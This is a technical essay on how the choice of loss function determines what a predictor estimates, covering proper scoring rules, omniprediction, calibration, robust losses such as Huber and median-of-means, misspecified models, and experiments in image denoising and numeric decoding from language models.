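Model A does better on the Brier score, and model B does better on log loss. Model A's error affects only users with thresholds between 2% and 7%, where log loss has large weights. Model B's error affects users with thresholds between 50% and 60%. Neither model is better for every user, so the choice of loss partly determines which users' mistakes count more.

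If one model has a lower cost than another at every threshold, every proper loss favours it. If a model can represent the true probabilities and is trained on unlimited data, every strictly proper loss leads to those probabilities. The weights influence where errors occur, which matters when errors are unavoidable, for instance because the model is too simple.

A developer who knows that all users have thresholds between 2% and 15% could put weight only on that range. The resulting loss would still be proper, but it would not reward the model for distinguishing a 40% risk from a 60% risk.

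### One predictor for many losses

Every strictly proper loss leads to the true probabilities, which suggests that a single predictor could serve everyone. In 2021, Gopalan and colleagues introduced omniprediction, a weaker and more attainable goal than finding the true probabilities. For every loss in a chosen family, an omnipredictor must support decisions at least as good as those of the best rule in a chosen set.

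Let g(x) be the predicted probability at input x. For each loss L in the family, let k(g(x)) be the decision that would minimise the expected loss if g(x) were correct. The requirement is

risk of k(g(X)) ≤ smallest risk of any rule in the set + ε.

The user adjusts the prediction to the loss without retraining the model or seeing more data.

The proof compares real outcomes with simulated ones drawn from the predictor's probabilities. Those probabilities are exactly right for the simulated outcomes, so the adjusted decision has a risk no higher than that of any rule in the set. If both risks stay the same when real outcomes replace the simulated ones, this also holds for the real outcomes.

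Calibration is enough to make the adjusted decision's average loss the same for both kinds of outcome, because that decision depends only on the reported probability. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the cases it gives a 20% probability turn out positive.

For a competing rule c, the change in risk is the average of

(Y − g(X)) · (L(c(X), 1) − L(c(X), 0)).

If c makes a yes-or-no decision, the second factor takes only two values. For every cost table, the average is then zero if the predictor is calibrated and its average prediction among the cases that c flags equals the share of those cases that are positive.

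Calibration alone does not ensure good decisions. Suppose that half of 1,000 people smoke, and that an illness affects 20% of the smokers and none of the others. A predictor that gives everyone 10% is calibrated. If a miss costs 17 and a false alarm costs 3, the threshold is 15%, so a user of this predictor flags nobody, at a total cost of 1,700. Flagging all smokers would cost only 1,200. The predictor fails the check on smokers because its average prediction for them is 10% and their actual rate is 20%.

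The group checks need little data. With 10,000 fresh cases and 1,000 rules to check, the chance that any group average is off by 0.05 or more is below 1%, by the Hoeffding bound. Each average is the error summed over the cases a rule flags and divided by all 10,000, so a small group can have large errors but a small average. Checking calibration takes further data, and the amount depends on how many different probabilities the model reports.

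Learning such a predictor is harder than checking one, but Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim showed in 2025 that its excess loss can shrink at nearly the best possible rate for a single loss known in advance. For a finite set of m rules, their method has an average excess loss of about √(log m / n) after n cases, apart from logarithmic factors. This holds for all losses that change no faster than a fixed rate as the prediction changes. Halving the excess takes about four times as many cases, whether the goal is one loss or all of them.

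The guarantee only compares an omnipredictor with the chosen set of rules, so its prediction for an individual can still be far from the true probability. The guarantee also assumes that the loss depends only on the decision and the outcome. In Elkan's example of card fraud, the costs also depend on the size of the payment. A predictor could be calibrated overall but give probabilities that are too low for large payments and too high for small ones, and the bank's adjusted decisions would then be wrong for both.

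### Wrong probabilities move the threshold

A threshold calculated from costs is correct only if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose each symptom appears in the data under two names, so a naive Bayes classifier that starts from even odds counts every piece of evidence twice. Its odds are then the square of the true odds. A patient with a 10% risk has true odds of 1 to 9, but the classifier gives odds of 1 to 81, a risk of 1.2%.

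If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the user flags patients with a reported risk of at least 4.8%. The model reports 4.8% when the true risk is 18.3%, so the user wrongly leaves patients with true risks between 4.8% and 18.3% unflagged. For 1,000 people with a true risk of 10%, this raises the expected cost from 900 to 2,000, where a false alarm costs 1. The model's accuracy at the usual cutoff of one half doesn't reveal the error, because squaring the odds keeps every patient on the correct side of that cutoff.

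This error can be fixed because the model still ranks patients correctly. With fresh data, the developer can find that 10% of patients with a reported risk of 1.2% are ill, and correct the reported risk. Choosing a cutoff directly from the data, as Elkan recommends for naive Bayes, also works, but only for one set of costs at a time.

Sometimes even unlimited data of the available kind cannot determine the probability. Suppose a bank lends to 60% of applicants and 5% of those borrowers default. The bank never learns whether the refused applicants would have defaulted, so the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 3% to 43%. If the bank's threshold is 1/6, it can't tell whether the average applicant's probability of default is above or below that threshold.

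*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues that values are inescapable when this kind of uncertainty limits what a society can learn about its policies. A scientist in Jeffrey's role can still report the whole range, but the user then needs a rule for acting on it. One candidate is Wald's minimax rule, which minimises the largest possible risk. Jeffrey thought it too pessimistic as a general policy but sensible under some conditions, which he said nobody had yet specified.

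### What a model discards

Recalibration cannot restore distinctions that the model no longer makes. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) studies which distinctions each loss requires. Many models first convert the input into an internal representation and then calculate a prediction from it. Sevetlidis calls a representation Bayes-sufficient for a loss if some final step can turn it into the best possible prediction for that loss. When the best prediction is unique, a Bayes-sufficient representation must distinguish any two inputs that need different predictions.

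Inputs with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 can therefore share one representation under zero-one loss, but not under log loss or the Brier score.

Sevetlidis demonstrates this with ten equally common types of case. The probability of the positive class is 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 in five of them, and 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 in the other five. A representation that records only which class is more probable is enough to achieve the lowest possible error rate, 25%. But the lowest log loss it allows is 0.562, compared with 0.504 for a representation that also records how probable that class is.

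The missing detail matters to someone who wants to change the costs. Suppose a miss costs 4 and a false alarm costs 1, so that cases should be flagged when their risk is above 0.2. A user who knows only the more probable class for each case, and that the negative group's average risk is 0.25, flags everybody, at a cost of 500 per 1,000 cases. A user who knew the risk of each type would leave the 0.05 and 0.15 types unflagged and reduce the cost to 400, which no adjustment of the class predictions can achieve.

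Sevetlidis also trained neural networks on noisy inputs generated from the same ten types. Some networks learned to predict the more probable class and others the probability. A second, simpler model then predicted each input's type from the network's internal representation. The table shows how often that prediction was correct, averaged over 30 runs. Guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

| Training target | Narrow representation | Wide representation |
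|---|---|---|
| More probable class | 21% | 37% |
| Probability | 48% | 58% |

All four kinds of network preserved the more probable class almost perfectly. The extra width let a class-trained network keep some detail that its task did not need, so training for one loss doesn't always destroy the information needed for another. But the comparison may exaggerate the effect of the loss, because the class-trained networks received the more probable class as their label. Ordinary training data contain individual outcomes, whose frequencies carry information about the probabilities.

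Sevetlidis found a similar pattern with photographs of animals and plants from iNaturalist. He took a network already trained on other images and trained it further to recognise either 40 biological families or the 277 species within them. With a narrow representation, a simple model could identify the species in 32% of test photographs after family training and 52% after species training. The figure was 46% before any further training, so training on families had made some information about species harder to recover. The experiment changed the labels rather than the loss, and failing to recover information doesn't prove that it is gone. Still, the result suggests keeping the original network if users may later need finer predictions.

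### What is left of each position

Jeffrey was right that no single verdict can serve users with different costs, but omniprediction shows that one predictor can serve them even if its estimates don't match every true probability. Estimating probabilities first is the better default when costs are uncertain or vary between users. A developer who trains directly on one user's cost table should have a specific reason, such as a model too limited to estimate probabilities well at every threshold.

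A weaker form of Rudner's claim that setting a probability is itself an acceptance still holds. An estimate need not contain a decision about any particular patient, but an imperfect one works better at some thresholds than at others. Developers can show this by publishing the loss from the model's errors over a range of thresholds instead of a single score. Levi's distinction still applies to research that leads to no immediate action.

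Douglas's argument is the hardest to answer by technical means, because no later adjustment can recover a borderline case that the labels recorded as certain. The form in which predictions are reported can cause the same problem. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers must make value judgments for practical reasons, including the form in which they have to communicate. If a hospital's software shows only "low", "medium" and "high" risk, with the first boundary at 10%, a doctor whose threshold is 4.8% can't tell which of the low-risk patients to test.

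## How far do the results hold with outliers, few data or a model that cannot fit the truth?

The target of squared error is the mean and that of absolute error is the median, whatever the sample looks like. But when the sample is small or contains outliers, minimising the matching loss is not always the most accurate way to estimate the target. When the model is too simple to fit the truth, two losses with the same target can lead to different rules.

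Which quantity the user wants is a separate question from which procedure estimates it best from the available data. Suppose an insurer needs mean claims but switches to absolute error because a few huge claims make the estimates unstable. The new estimates may be steadier, but they are estimates of the median claim instead of the mean.

### Outliers and precision

If the last of the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 4 and 10 is changed to 100, the mean rises from 3 to 21 while the median stays at 1. One wrong value can move the mean by any amount, but even if two of the five values are wrong, the median still lies within the range of the other three. Whether the median is better depends on where the 100 came from. If someone typed an extra zero, 21 is a badly wrong estimate of the mean. If the 100 is a real insurance claim, the insurer still has to cover it and so needs the mean.

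When the distribution is symmetric and its mean and median coincide, the choice between squared and absolute error affects only the precision of the estimate. Patton (2019) proves in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* that any weighted average of a loss for the mean and a loss for the median then targets this same value.

The variance of the sample mean is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one outcome. For the sample median, start with the share of outcomes that fall below the true median m. This share varies around one half with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The sample median has to shift far enough to make up the difference, and a small shift of t passes a share f(m)·t of the outcomes, where f(m) is the density at the median. Its typical error is therefore 1/(2√n·f(m)), and its variance is about

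1 / (4n·f(m)²).

*Asymptotics for minimisers of convex processes* (2011) proves this for large samples, provided the density is positive and continuous at m.

For normal errors the formula gives πσ²/(2n), which is 1.57 times the variance of the mean, so the median needs 157 outcomes to be as precise as the mean is with 100. For Laplace errors, whose density has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides, the median has half the variance of the mean, because the density at the centre is higher than for normal errors with the same σ. *On asymptotically efficient maximum likelihood estimation of linear functionals* (2019) warns that the median may not be the best choice in small Laplace samples. With five outcomes, its variance is 88% of the mean's rather than half.

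When the distribution is skewed, comparing variances is not enough to choose between the sample mean and the sample median, because they estimate different numbers. Suppose waiting times have an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. The median is 0.69 hours, and the sample mean and sample median both have a variance of about 1/n. With 10,000 waits, each is usually within 0.02 hours of the value it estimates, so the sample median is a precise estimate of a number 0.31 hours below the mean. Testing on new data doesn't show which one to use either, because each scores better under the loss that matches it. *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (2025) makes this point in arguing that researchers must disclose in advance the loss used for ranking.

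### Huber loss

Peter Huber proposed a compromise in 1964, which treats small errors like squared error and large ones like absolute error. For a threshold a that the user chooses,

L(z, y) = ½(z − y)² if |z − y| ≤ a, and a|z − y| − ½a² otherwise.

Under Huber loss, each outcome pulls on the prediction in proportion to its distance, as under squared error, but the pull is capped at the threshold *a*. The best prediction is the point where the capped pulls sum to zero, which Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, calls the Huber mean. With a threshold of 3, the Huber mean of the five outcomes is 2, where the pulls are −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3.

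| Loss | Best prediction, last outcome 10 | Best prediction, last outcome 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 |
| Huber, a = 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Huber, a = 30 | 3 | 8.75 |
| Squared error | 3 | 21 |

The Huber mean approaches the median as the threshold shrinks towards zero, and the mean as the threshold grows. For a skewed distribution, any threshold in between usually gives neither. In Taggart's example of an exponential distribution with mean 1, a threshold of 0.6 gives about 0.75.

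This is not a defect if Huber loss describes how much errors matter to users. Taggart explains that the Australian Bureau of Meteorology adopted it for daily maximum temperatures after considering what the public would tolerate. The bureau preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. It also preferred errors of 9°C and 0°C to errors of 8°C and 4°C, because a 9°C error does barely more harm to a forecaster's reputation than an 8°C error. Absolute error contradicts the first preference, and squared error contradicts the second. Huber loss with a threshold of 3°C agrees with both.

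Huber loss with a fixed threshold can be biased if the user wants the mean. Feng and Wu (2020), in *A Statistical Learning Assessment of Huber Regression*, give an example in which the noise has mean zero but a longer tail above than below, with its median at −0.25. They prove that for any fixed threshold, the best Huber prediction differs from the conditional mean by a non-zero amount that is the same at every input. With a threshold of 1, the difference works out at −0.12, about halfway to the median. Neither more data nor a more flexible model reduces it.

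### A loss that ignores small errors

Support vector machines for regression commonly use the ε-insensitive loss,

L(z, y) = max(0, |y − z| − ε),

which charges nothing for errors up to ε and otherwise grows like absolute error. It looks like a harmless variant of a loss for the median. But Steinwart and Christmann, in *How SVMs can estimate quantiles and the median*, guarantee that it recovers the conditional median only under certain conditions. The median must be unique, the conditional distributions must be symmetric, no single value may have positive probability, and some outcomes must fall close to a distance of ε from the median.

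Symmetry is needed because a small change in the prediction z changes the loss only for outcomes more than ε away, so the best prediction has equal probability below z − ε and above z + ε. For the five outcomes and ε = 2, the best prediction is 2 instead of the median, 1. For the exponential distribution with mean 1 and ε = 1, it is 1.13, which is higher than both the median and the mean, so the loss does not generally estimate a value between the two.

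The last condition rules out ties. If all outcomes lie within 1 of the median and ε is 2, every prediction within 1 of the median ties at zero loss.

### Estimating a mean from heavy-tailed data

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, as with insurance claims. The user may still need the mean, so the task is to limit the influence of extreme values without estimating a different quantity.

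One method is to let the Huber threshold grow with the sample. Feng and Wu show that the estimate can then converge to the conditional mean even if the outcome's variance is infinite, provided that a moment slightly higher than the first is finite. A low threshold gives more protection against extreme values, and a high one gives less bias. For skewed errors with finite variance, *Distributed Adaptive Huber Regression* (2021) cites a threshold proportional to

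σ·√(N / (p + log N)),

where N is the number of examples and p the number of coefficients. With ten coefficients, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the threshold about ninefold. At this threshold the estimates stay much closer to the true coefficients than those of least squares.

Median-of-means uses no threshold. It splits the outcomes into k equal groups, takes the mean of each group and reports the median of the k means. Suppose the five outcomes occur three times over, but someone typed one of the 10s as 100. The overall mean is 9. With three groups that each contain one full set, the group means are 3, 3 and 21, and their median is 3, the correct mean. The plain median of all fifteen values is 1.

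In *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) prove a bound on the error in two steps, assuming only a finite variance.

1. If a group contains m outcomes, its mean lies within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least 3/4, by Chebyshev's inequality.
2. The median of the group means can be further away only if at least half of the groups are. The chance of this is at most e^(−k/8), which falls quickly as the number of groups grows.

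With about 8·log(1/δ) groups, the error is therefore at most σ·√(32·log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. If we assume only that the variance is finite, the best such bound for the ordinary sample mean is essentially σ/√(nδ). The table gives both bounds for 10,000 outcomes, in units of σ.

| Allowed chance of a larger error (δ) | Sample mean | Median-of-means | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 37 |
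| 0.1% | 0.32 | 0.15 | 56 |
| One in a million | 10 | 0.21 | 111 |

The advantage appears only when the user wants very high confidence. These are also bounds for the least favourable distributions, and for normal outcomes the sample mean is the best estimator at every sample size and confidence level. Median-of-means also requires the user to choose δ before calculating the estimate, since the number of groups depends on it. With a finite third moment, the number of groups can grow with the sample instead, but the estimate's variance then approaches 1.57 times that of the sample mean. This is the same factor as for the median of normal data, because means of large groups are nearly normal. *Efficient median of means estimator* (Minsker, 2023) describes a modified version whose bounds have nearly the best possible constants.

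Extreme values cause a similar problem for proofs about whole prediction rules. The bound given earlier for empirical risk minimisation covers losses between 0 and 1. Mendelson (2014), in *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions*, notes that the classical results assume bounded outcomes and a loss with limited slope. These assumptions exclude even linear regression with squared error and normally distributed noise. Mendelson drops them and separates two sources of error. The first, which does not depend on the loss, arises because two rules can agree on every training input and still differ elsewhere. The second is noise in the outcomes, and its effect depends on the loss.

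### When the model cannot fit

A model is misspecified if none of its rules equals the target quantity at every input. Navas describes the loss and the model as separate choices, since the target determines which losses are consistent but doesn't limit the model. Any strictly consistent loss leads to the target if the model can represent it, but when the model is misspecified, the effect of each choice depends on the other.

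Suppose the inputs 0, 1 and 2 are equally common, the outcome is always x², and the rule must have the form b·x. There is no noise, so the mean and the median at each input are both x². A flexible model would return 0, 1 and 4 under any of the losses below. The Poisson-type loss is the Bregman loss

L(z, y) = y·log(y/z) − y + z,

with the first term set to zero when y = 0. Like squared error, it is consistent for the mean. The table gives total losses over the three inputs.

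| Slope b | Predictions at x = 0, 1, 2 | Squared error | Poisson-type loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 0, 1.67, 3.33 | 0.89 | **0.22** | 1.33 |
| 1.8 | 0, 1.8, 3.6 | **0.80** | 0.23 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4 | 1.00 | 0.31 | **1.00** |

A line through the origin cannot fit both outcomes, 1 and 4, and each loss splits the error between the two points differently. Absolute error fits the point at x = 2 exactly, because changing the slope moves the prediction there twice as much as at x = 1. The Poisson-type loss makes the predictions sum to 5, the total of the outcomes. Squared error makes the errors sum to zero when each is multiplied by its x.

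A flexible model can bring the excess risk to zero for all Bregman losses at once. A rigid model cannot, so each loss selects the rule that is nearest to the true conditional means by its own measure. (In the earlier example of linear classifiers, surrogates that work for unrestricted rules failed for the same reason.)

The mix of inputs also affects the best rigid rule, though not the best flexible one. If x = 1 becomes nine times as common as x = 2, squared error gives a slope of 1.31 instead of 1.8. A rigid rule trained on one population may therefore approximate another poorly, even if x² describes both.

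Patton works out a case in which the input X is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1, the outcome is X² plus independent noise, and the model is a straight line with an intercept. Patton fits the line with three Bregman losses from one family, all with the conditional mean as their target. One is squared error, another gives more weight to errors where the forecast is low, and the third gives more weight to errors where it is high.

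| Loss | Best line | At X = 0 | At X = 1 | At X = 2 | At X = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on low forecasts | 0.75 + X | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Squared error | 2X | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| More weight on high forecasts | −3 + 4X | −3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| True mean | X² | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The three lines have slopes from 1 to 4, even though all are fitted to the same target with unlimited data. The steep line is exactly right at X = 3 and far too low at X = 0. If X has mean zero instead, every loss in this family gives the same flat line, so the choice of loss does not always matter when the model is misspecified.

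The approximation that squared error selects can also score poorly on another reasonable measure. Li, Han and Jun (2026), in *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression*, judge a rule by its average absolute distance from the conditional mean. Suppose the true mean is 0 everywhere and the model contains only two rules. Rule A predicts 1 for 1% of inputs and 0 for the rest, while rule B predicts 0.05 for all of them. Rule A has the smaller average distance, 0.01 compared with 0.05. But squared error selects rule B, because its average squared distance is 0.0025 and rule A's is 0.01. If rule A's errors become rarer, a suitable rule B can be worse by any factor and squared error will still select it. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for log loss.

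Training with absolute error would not solve this, because with skewed outcomes it approximates the median. Li and colleagues instead study a method that Baraud and Maillard introduced in 2025. It tests each rule f against every other rule h in the model by averaging

(Y − f(X)) · sign(h(X) − f(X)).

The average is high if the outcomes tend to lie on the same side of f as h does. The method selects the rule whose strongest challenger has the lowest average. In the example, rule A's challenger averages 0.01 and rule B's averages 0.049, so it selects rule A. The selected rule's average distance is at most three times the smallest in the model, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. No method that must return a rule from the model can guarantee a factor below three.

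### Choosing among losses with the same target

When a model cannot fit the truth, one rule is rarely best under every loss for the target, so the choice of loss still matters. Mühlemann and Ziegel (2025) show this in *T-calibration in semi-parametric models* for models that can shift all predictions up or down by the same small amount. If one rule in such a model is best under every consistent loss for the mean, it must be calibrated, meaning that cases with the same prediction have that prediction as their mean outcome. A sloping line in one input is calibrated only if it is the true conditional mean. For any other sloping line, another line therefore does better under some consistent loss.

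In their most extreme example, X is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the outcome is again X² plus noise, and the model is b·X without an intercept. No slope is worse than another under every loss, because some users care about only a single threshold. Any real number is therefore a defensible slope. For someone who only needs to know whether the mean exceeds 9, a slope of 3 is as good as any, because 3X and X² both pass 9 at X = 3. This slope misses the cases below −3, but no line through the origin can catch both sides. Someone with a threshold of 4 would choose a slope of 2 or −2.

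An analyst with plenty of data can therefore check a model by fitting it under several losses for the same target. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error, that is evidence that the model does not fit. Measuring how badly it fits is harder. Mühlemann and Ziegel hoped to measure this with the set of defensible parameters, but found the set difficult to use even with one input and an increasing true mean.

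Patton concludes that forecasters should be told the exact loss that will score them, as well as which quantity to predict, so that they can fit imperfect models with that loss in mind. Patton found that the ranking of US inflation forecasts depended on the loss. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts beat those from a survey of professional forecasters, which beat those from a survey of consumers. The rankings changed under other Bregman losses that penalise errors in one direction more heavily.

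Even when the models are correct, the ranking of two forecasters with different information can depend on the loss. In one of Patton's examples, one forecaster sees a regular signal of modest changes and another sees a rare signal of a crisis. Both report the correct mean given what they know. The first ranks higher under losses that put enough extra weight on high forecasts, and the second ranks higher under losses that put more weight on low forecasts. Patton proves that a ranking by squared error holds for every Bregman loss if the models are correct and free of estimation error and one forecaster knows everything the other does.

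Training with the loss used for scoring is a sensible default for a misspecified model when data are plentiful. With few data, Patton warns, another loss may give a lower total error if its estimates vary less, even though they centre on slightly different parameters. A simple but wrong model can beat the correct one for the same reason. Patton simulated a series that depends on its last five values and estimated the correct model from 100 observations at a time. Repeating the last value did better than the estimated model under squared error, because it required no estimation, but the estimated model did better under Bregman losses further from squared error.

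Some targets, such as the variance, have no consistent loss of their own. A model can instead learn the means of Y and Y² together, by minimising a weighted sum of two losses, and estimate the variance from them. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (Hu and Kash, 2025) studies how the weights affect the result when the model cannot match both means. In the paper's simulations, the estimate of the target moved steadily in one direction as a weight increased, and the best choice was often to set one weight to zero.

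The five outcomes illustrate this. Their mean is 3, the mean of their squares is 23.4 and their variance is 14.4. A Poisson distribution's mean and variance both equal θ, and the mean of its squares is θ + θ², so it cannot match all three. Fitting only the mean gives a variance of 3. Fitting the mean and the mean of the squares with equally weighted squared errors gives 4.35, and fitting only the mean of the squares gives 4.36. This last estimate is the closest, but it is still less than a third of the true variance, and only a different model can remove the difference.

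## What have experiments shown when only the loss is changed?

Changing the loss should change the predictions a great deal when the mean, median and mode of the outcome are far apart, and little when they coincide. Experiments with images, forecasts and language models mostly support this. They also show that two losses with the same target can still produce different networks, because large errors influence training more under one loss than the other.

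### Cleaning images without clean examples

A network that removes noise from photographs normally learns from noisy images paired with clean versions of the same scenes. In *Noise2Noise*, Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) replaced each clean version with a second noisy one. The network cannot predict the random noise in the second image, so the best it can do is predict the value that minimizes its average loss. Under squared error, that value is the mean of the noisy targets, which equals the mean of the clean targets if the noise averages to zero.

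The usual measure of quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), a rescaled mean squared error that rises by 10 dB when the error falls to a tenth. Across three sets of test photographs with Gaussian noise, the network scored 31.61 dB after training on noisy targets and 31.63 dB after training on clean ones. With Poisson noise, whose strength depends on brightness, the scores were 30.57 and 30.59 dB.

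Squared error fails when the corruption does not average to zero. Lehtinen and colleagues covered images with random text in random colours, hiding up to about half of the pixels. Training with squared error shifted the restored pictures towards medium grey, the average colour of the text. But most pixels kept their true colour, so the median was correct, and training with absolute error restored the pictures even though the network never saw a clean one.

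Random-valued impulse noise is harder. It replaces each pixel, with some probability, by a random colour. The table shows what each loss estimates for a pixel whose true brightness is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, if the random values are spread evenly over that scale.

| Share of pixels replaced | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
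| 90% | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

The networks behaved in the same way. Absolute error gave good results as long as less than half of the pixels were random, but above that it too pulled bright and dark areas towards grey. To approximate the mode, Lehtinen and colleagues used the loss

L(z, y) = (|z − y| + ε)^γ,

with a tiny ε, and lowered γ from 2 to 0 during training. At γ = 2 this is practically squared error. As γ approaches 0, the loss is close to 1 for almost any error and falls only when the prediction is nearly exact, as zero-one loss does. The results showed little bias even with 90% of the pixels replaced. This does not contradict the proofs that no loss elicits the mode of a continuous outcome, because here the true colour has a positive probability of its own.

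### A loss that makes images too dark

Computer-generated images show how much harm a mismatched loss can do. Rendering software estimates the brightness of each pixel by averaging over random paths of light. When it uses only a small number of paths, the image is noisy and a few pixels are far too bright. Screens cannot display the full range of brightness, so software compresses it with a curve that flattens at high brightness.

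Lehtinen and colleagues trained networks on images with only eight light paths per pixel and compared several losses on one scene. The three networks in the table received the same compressed input.

| Training loss | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| No network (noisy image) | 11.3 dB |
| Squared error on brightness | 25.4 dB |
| Squared error on compressed brightness | 15.5 dB |
| Squared error ÷ prediction² | 30.1 dB |

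Compressing the targets made the restored image visibly too dark. Averaging the logarithms of house prices and converting back likewise gives a figure below the mean price. Without compression, squared error estimates the mean, as it should, but the rare bright pixels dominate training.

The last loss needed a trick. Minimised in full, squared error divided by the squared prediction estimates a mean that gives large outcomes extra weight. Lehtinen and colleagues therefore treated the denominator as a constant when they calculated the slope. The slope is then proportional to

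(z − y) / (z + 0.01)²,

which has the form h(z)(z − y) required of a loss for the mean. Apart from the 0.01, it is the slope of QLIKE, the ratio-based loss for volatility forecasts. The network thus estimates the ordinary mean, while errors in bright regions have less influence on training.

*Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training* (2025) later returned to compressing both the prediction and the noisy target. It derives bounds on the resulting bias and uses them to choose compression curves that keep the bias small.

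### Where the loss made little difference in denoising

Another follow-up, *Improved Noise2Noise Denoising with Limited Data*, compared networks' outputs with the statistics they should estimate, the mean and the median at each pixel across 99 noisy versions of an image. The output of a network trained with squared error resembled the mean image, and the output of one trained with absolute error resembled the median image.

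When the noise is symmetric, training with squared error and training with absolute error should produce nearly the same picture. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Noise2Noise Revisited*, trained one network design with each loss on pairs of images with Gaussian noise and tested it on 24 photographs under 14 noise settings. In the first training run, absolute error beat squared error in every setting, but only by 0.09 to 0.78 dB. Over three runs with different random starting points, it did better in 13 of the 14 settings.

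Absolute error did better even though the signal-to-noise ratio is a measure of squared error. Shang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the training process. Under squared error, a pixel's influence on each update grows with its error, so a few badly wrong pixels can dominate, whereas absolute error gives every pixel the same influence. They also suggest, but did not test, that the gap arose because the strength of the training noise varied between images, which produces more extreme errors than noise of one fixed strength would. Their results did not support a third explanation, that absolute error helps by leaving more of the network's weights near zero. A separate penalty pushed 91% of the weights close to zero without reproducing the advantage.

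Shang and colleagues then replaced 5% of the pixels in the training targets with black or white. At a medium noise level, performance fell by 1.04 dB for the squared-error network and by 0.07 dB for the absolute-error network. The corruption shifts the mean of the targets but hardly changes their median.

On a standard set of real smartphone photographs, networks trained on artificial noise improved the noisy originals by 0.8 to 3.7 dB, depending on the loss, while networks trained on pairs of real noisy photographs improved them by 9.4 to 11.0 dB. Training on the real pairs added about 8 dB, roughly a sixfold reduction in squared error, whereas among networks trained on those pairs, the losses' average results differed by only 1.4 dB. In a control experiment with squared error, about 5 dB of the gain came from the more suitable scenes and 3 dB from the more realistic noise.

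The loss mattered more when the test images were unlike the training images. On images with strong artificial noise, the network trained on real photographs with absolute error scored 11.2 dB, worse than the 14.9 dB of the untouched noisy images. The same network trained with squared error scored 21.0 dB. With Huber loss, which treats small errors like squared error, it scored 20.4 dB. The Huber threshold had to be far below the conventional value of 1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no error exceeds 1, and Huber loss with the conventional threshold is just squared error. Shang and colleagues used one fairly small network throughout, and the dB scores would differ for larger ones.

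None of these losses helps if both noisy images contain the same noise, since the network then learns to keep it. Stripes and other structured noise cause a similar problem for methods that make their training pairs from a single image. *Median2Median* (Wang and Wang, 2025) changes how such pairs are made but keeps the usual training loss. For each pixel, the method collects several estimates from neighbouring pixels and keeps the three closest to the median, on the assumption that stripes have distorted the others most.

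### Scoring forecasts with the wrong loss

Gneiting's simulation of daily price forecasts involves no training, and only the loss used for scoring changes. It includes an optimist who always forecasts 5, along with the informed forecaster and the pessimist. The last row of the table is for a forecaster who has full information and reports the best forecast for whichever loss is in use.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error ÷ forecast |
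|---|---|---|---|
| True mean | **5.07** | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Always 0.05 | 7.61 | **0.96** | 19.24 |
| Always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | **0.87** |
| Best for the loss | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Among the first three forecasters, each loss has a different winner, and two of the winners know nothing about the market.

The reason is that the prices are skewed. Gneiting generates each price by squaring a normally distributed number with mean zero and variance σ², where σ² changes from day to day. Each day's price therefore has a mean of σ² but a median of only 0.455σ². The price is below σ² whenever the number lies within one standard deviation of zero, which happens 68% of the time. The informed forecaster is therefore too high on about two days in three, and absolute error penalises each overestimate in proportion to its size.

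The near tie with the pessimist is partly a coincidence. The long-run average price is 1, so always forecasting 0 would give an average absolute error of 1, which is worse than forecasting the true mean. Raising the forecast to 0.05 brings it closer to the price on most days and lowers the average error just enough to beat the true mean.

Dividing the error by the forecast raises the optimal forecast to 2.366σ², and a constant forecast of 5 then scores better than the true mean. Gneiting concludes that forecasters need to know either the loss or the quantity they are supposed to predict.

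### Numbers from language models

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers. When the answer is a number, users commonly take the most probable one, which is the best choice under zero-one loss. If answers are scored by squared error instead, the mean of the model's distribution should do better, and using it requires no further training.

*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model predicts a product review's star rating, assigning probabilities of 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three and 0.4 to five. The most probable rating is five, the median is three and the mean is 3.2. Under these probabilities, predicting five has an expected absolute error of 1.8, compared with 1.4 for predicting three.

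They tested the idea on 1,500 examples from each of two tasks. The first was to rate how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5, scored by root mean squared error. The second was to predict star ratings for Amazon reviews, scored by absolute error. They drew 16 answers per example from Google's PaLM-2 models and calculated a weighted mean for the first task and a weighted median for the second. They compared the results with greedy decoding, which adds the most probable piece of text at each step.

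| Model size | Similarity, greedy | Similarity, mean | Stars, greedy | Stars, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1.078 | **1.028** | 0.495 | **0.474** |
| Medium | 0.685 | **0.649** | 0.301 | **0.285** |
| Largest | 0.628 | **0.610** | 0.294 | **0.291** |

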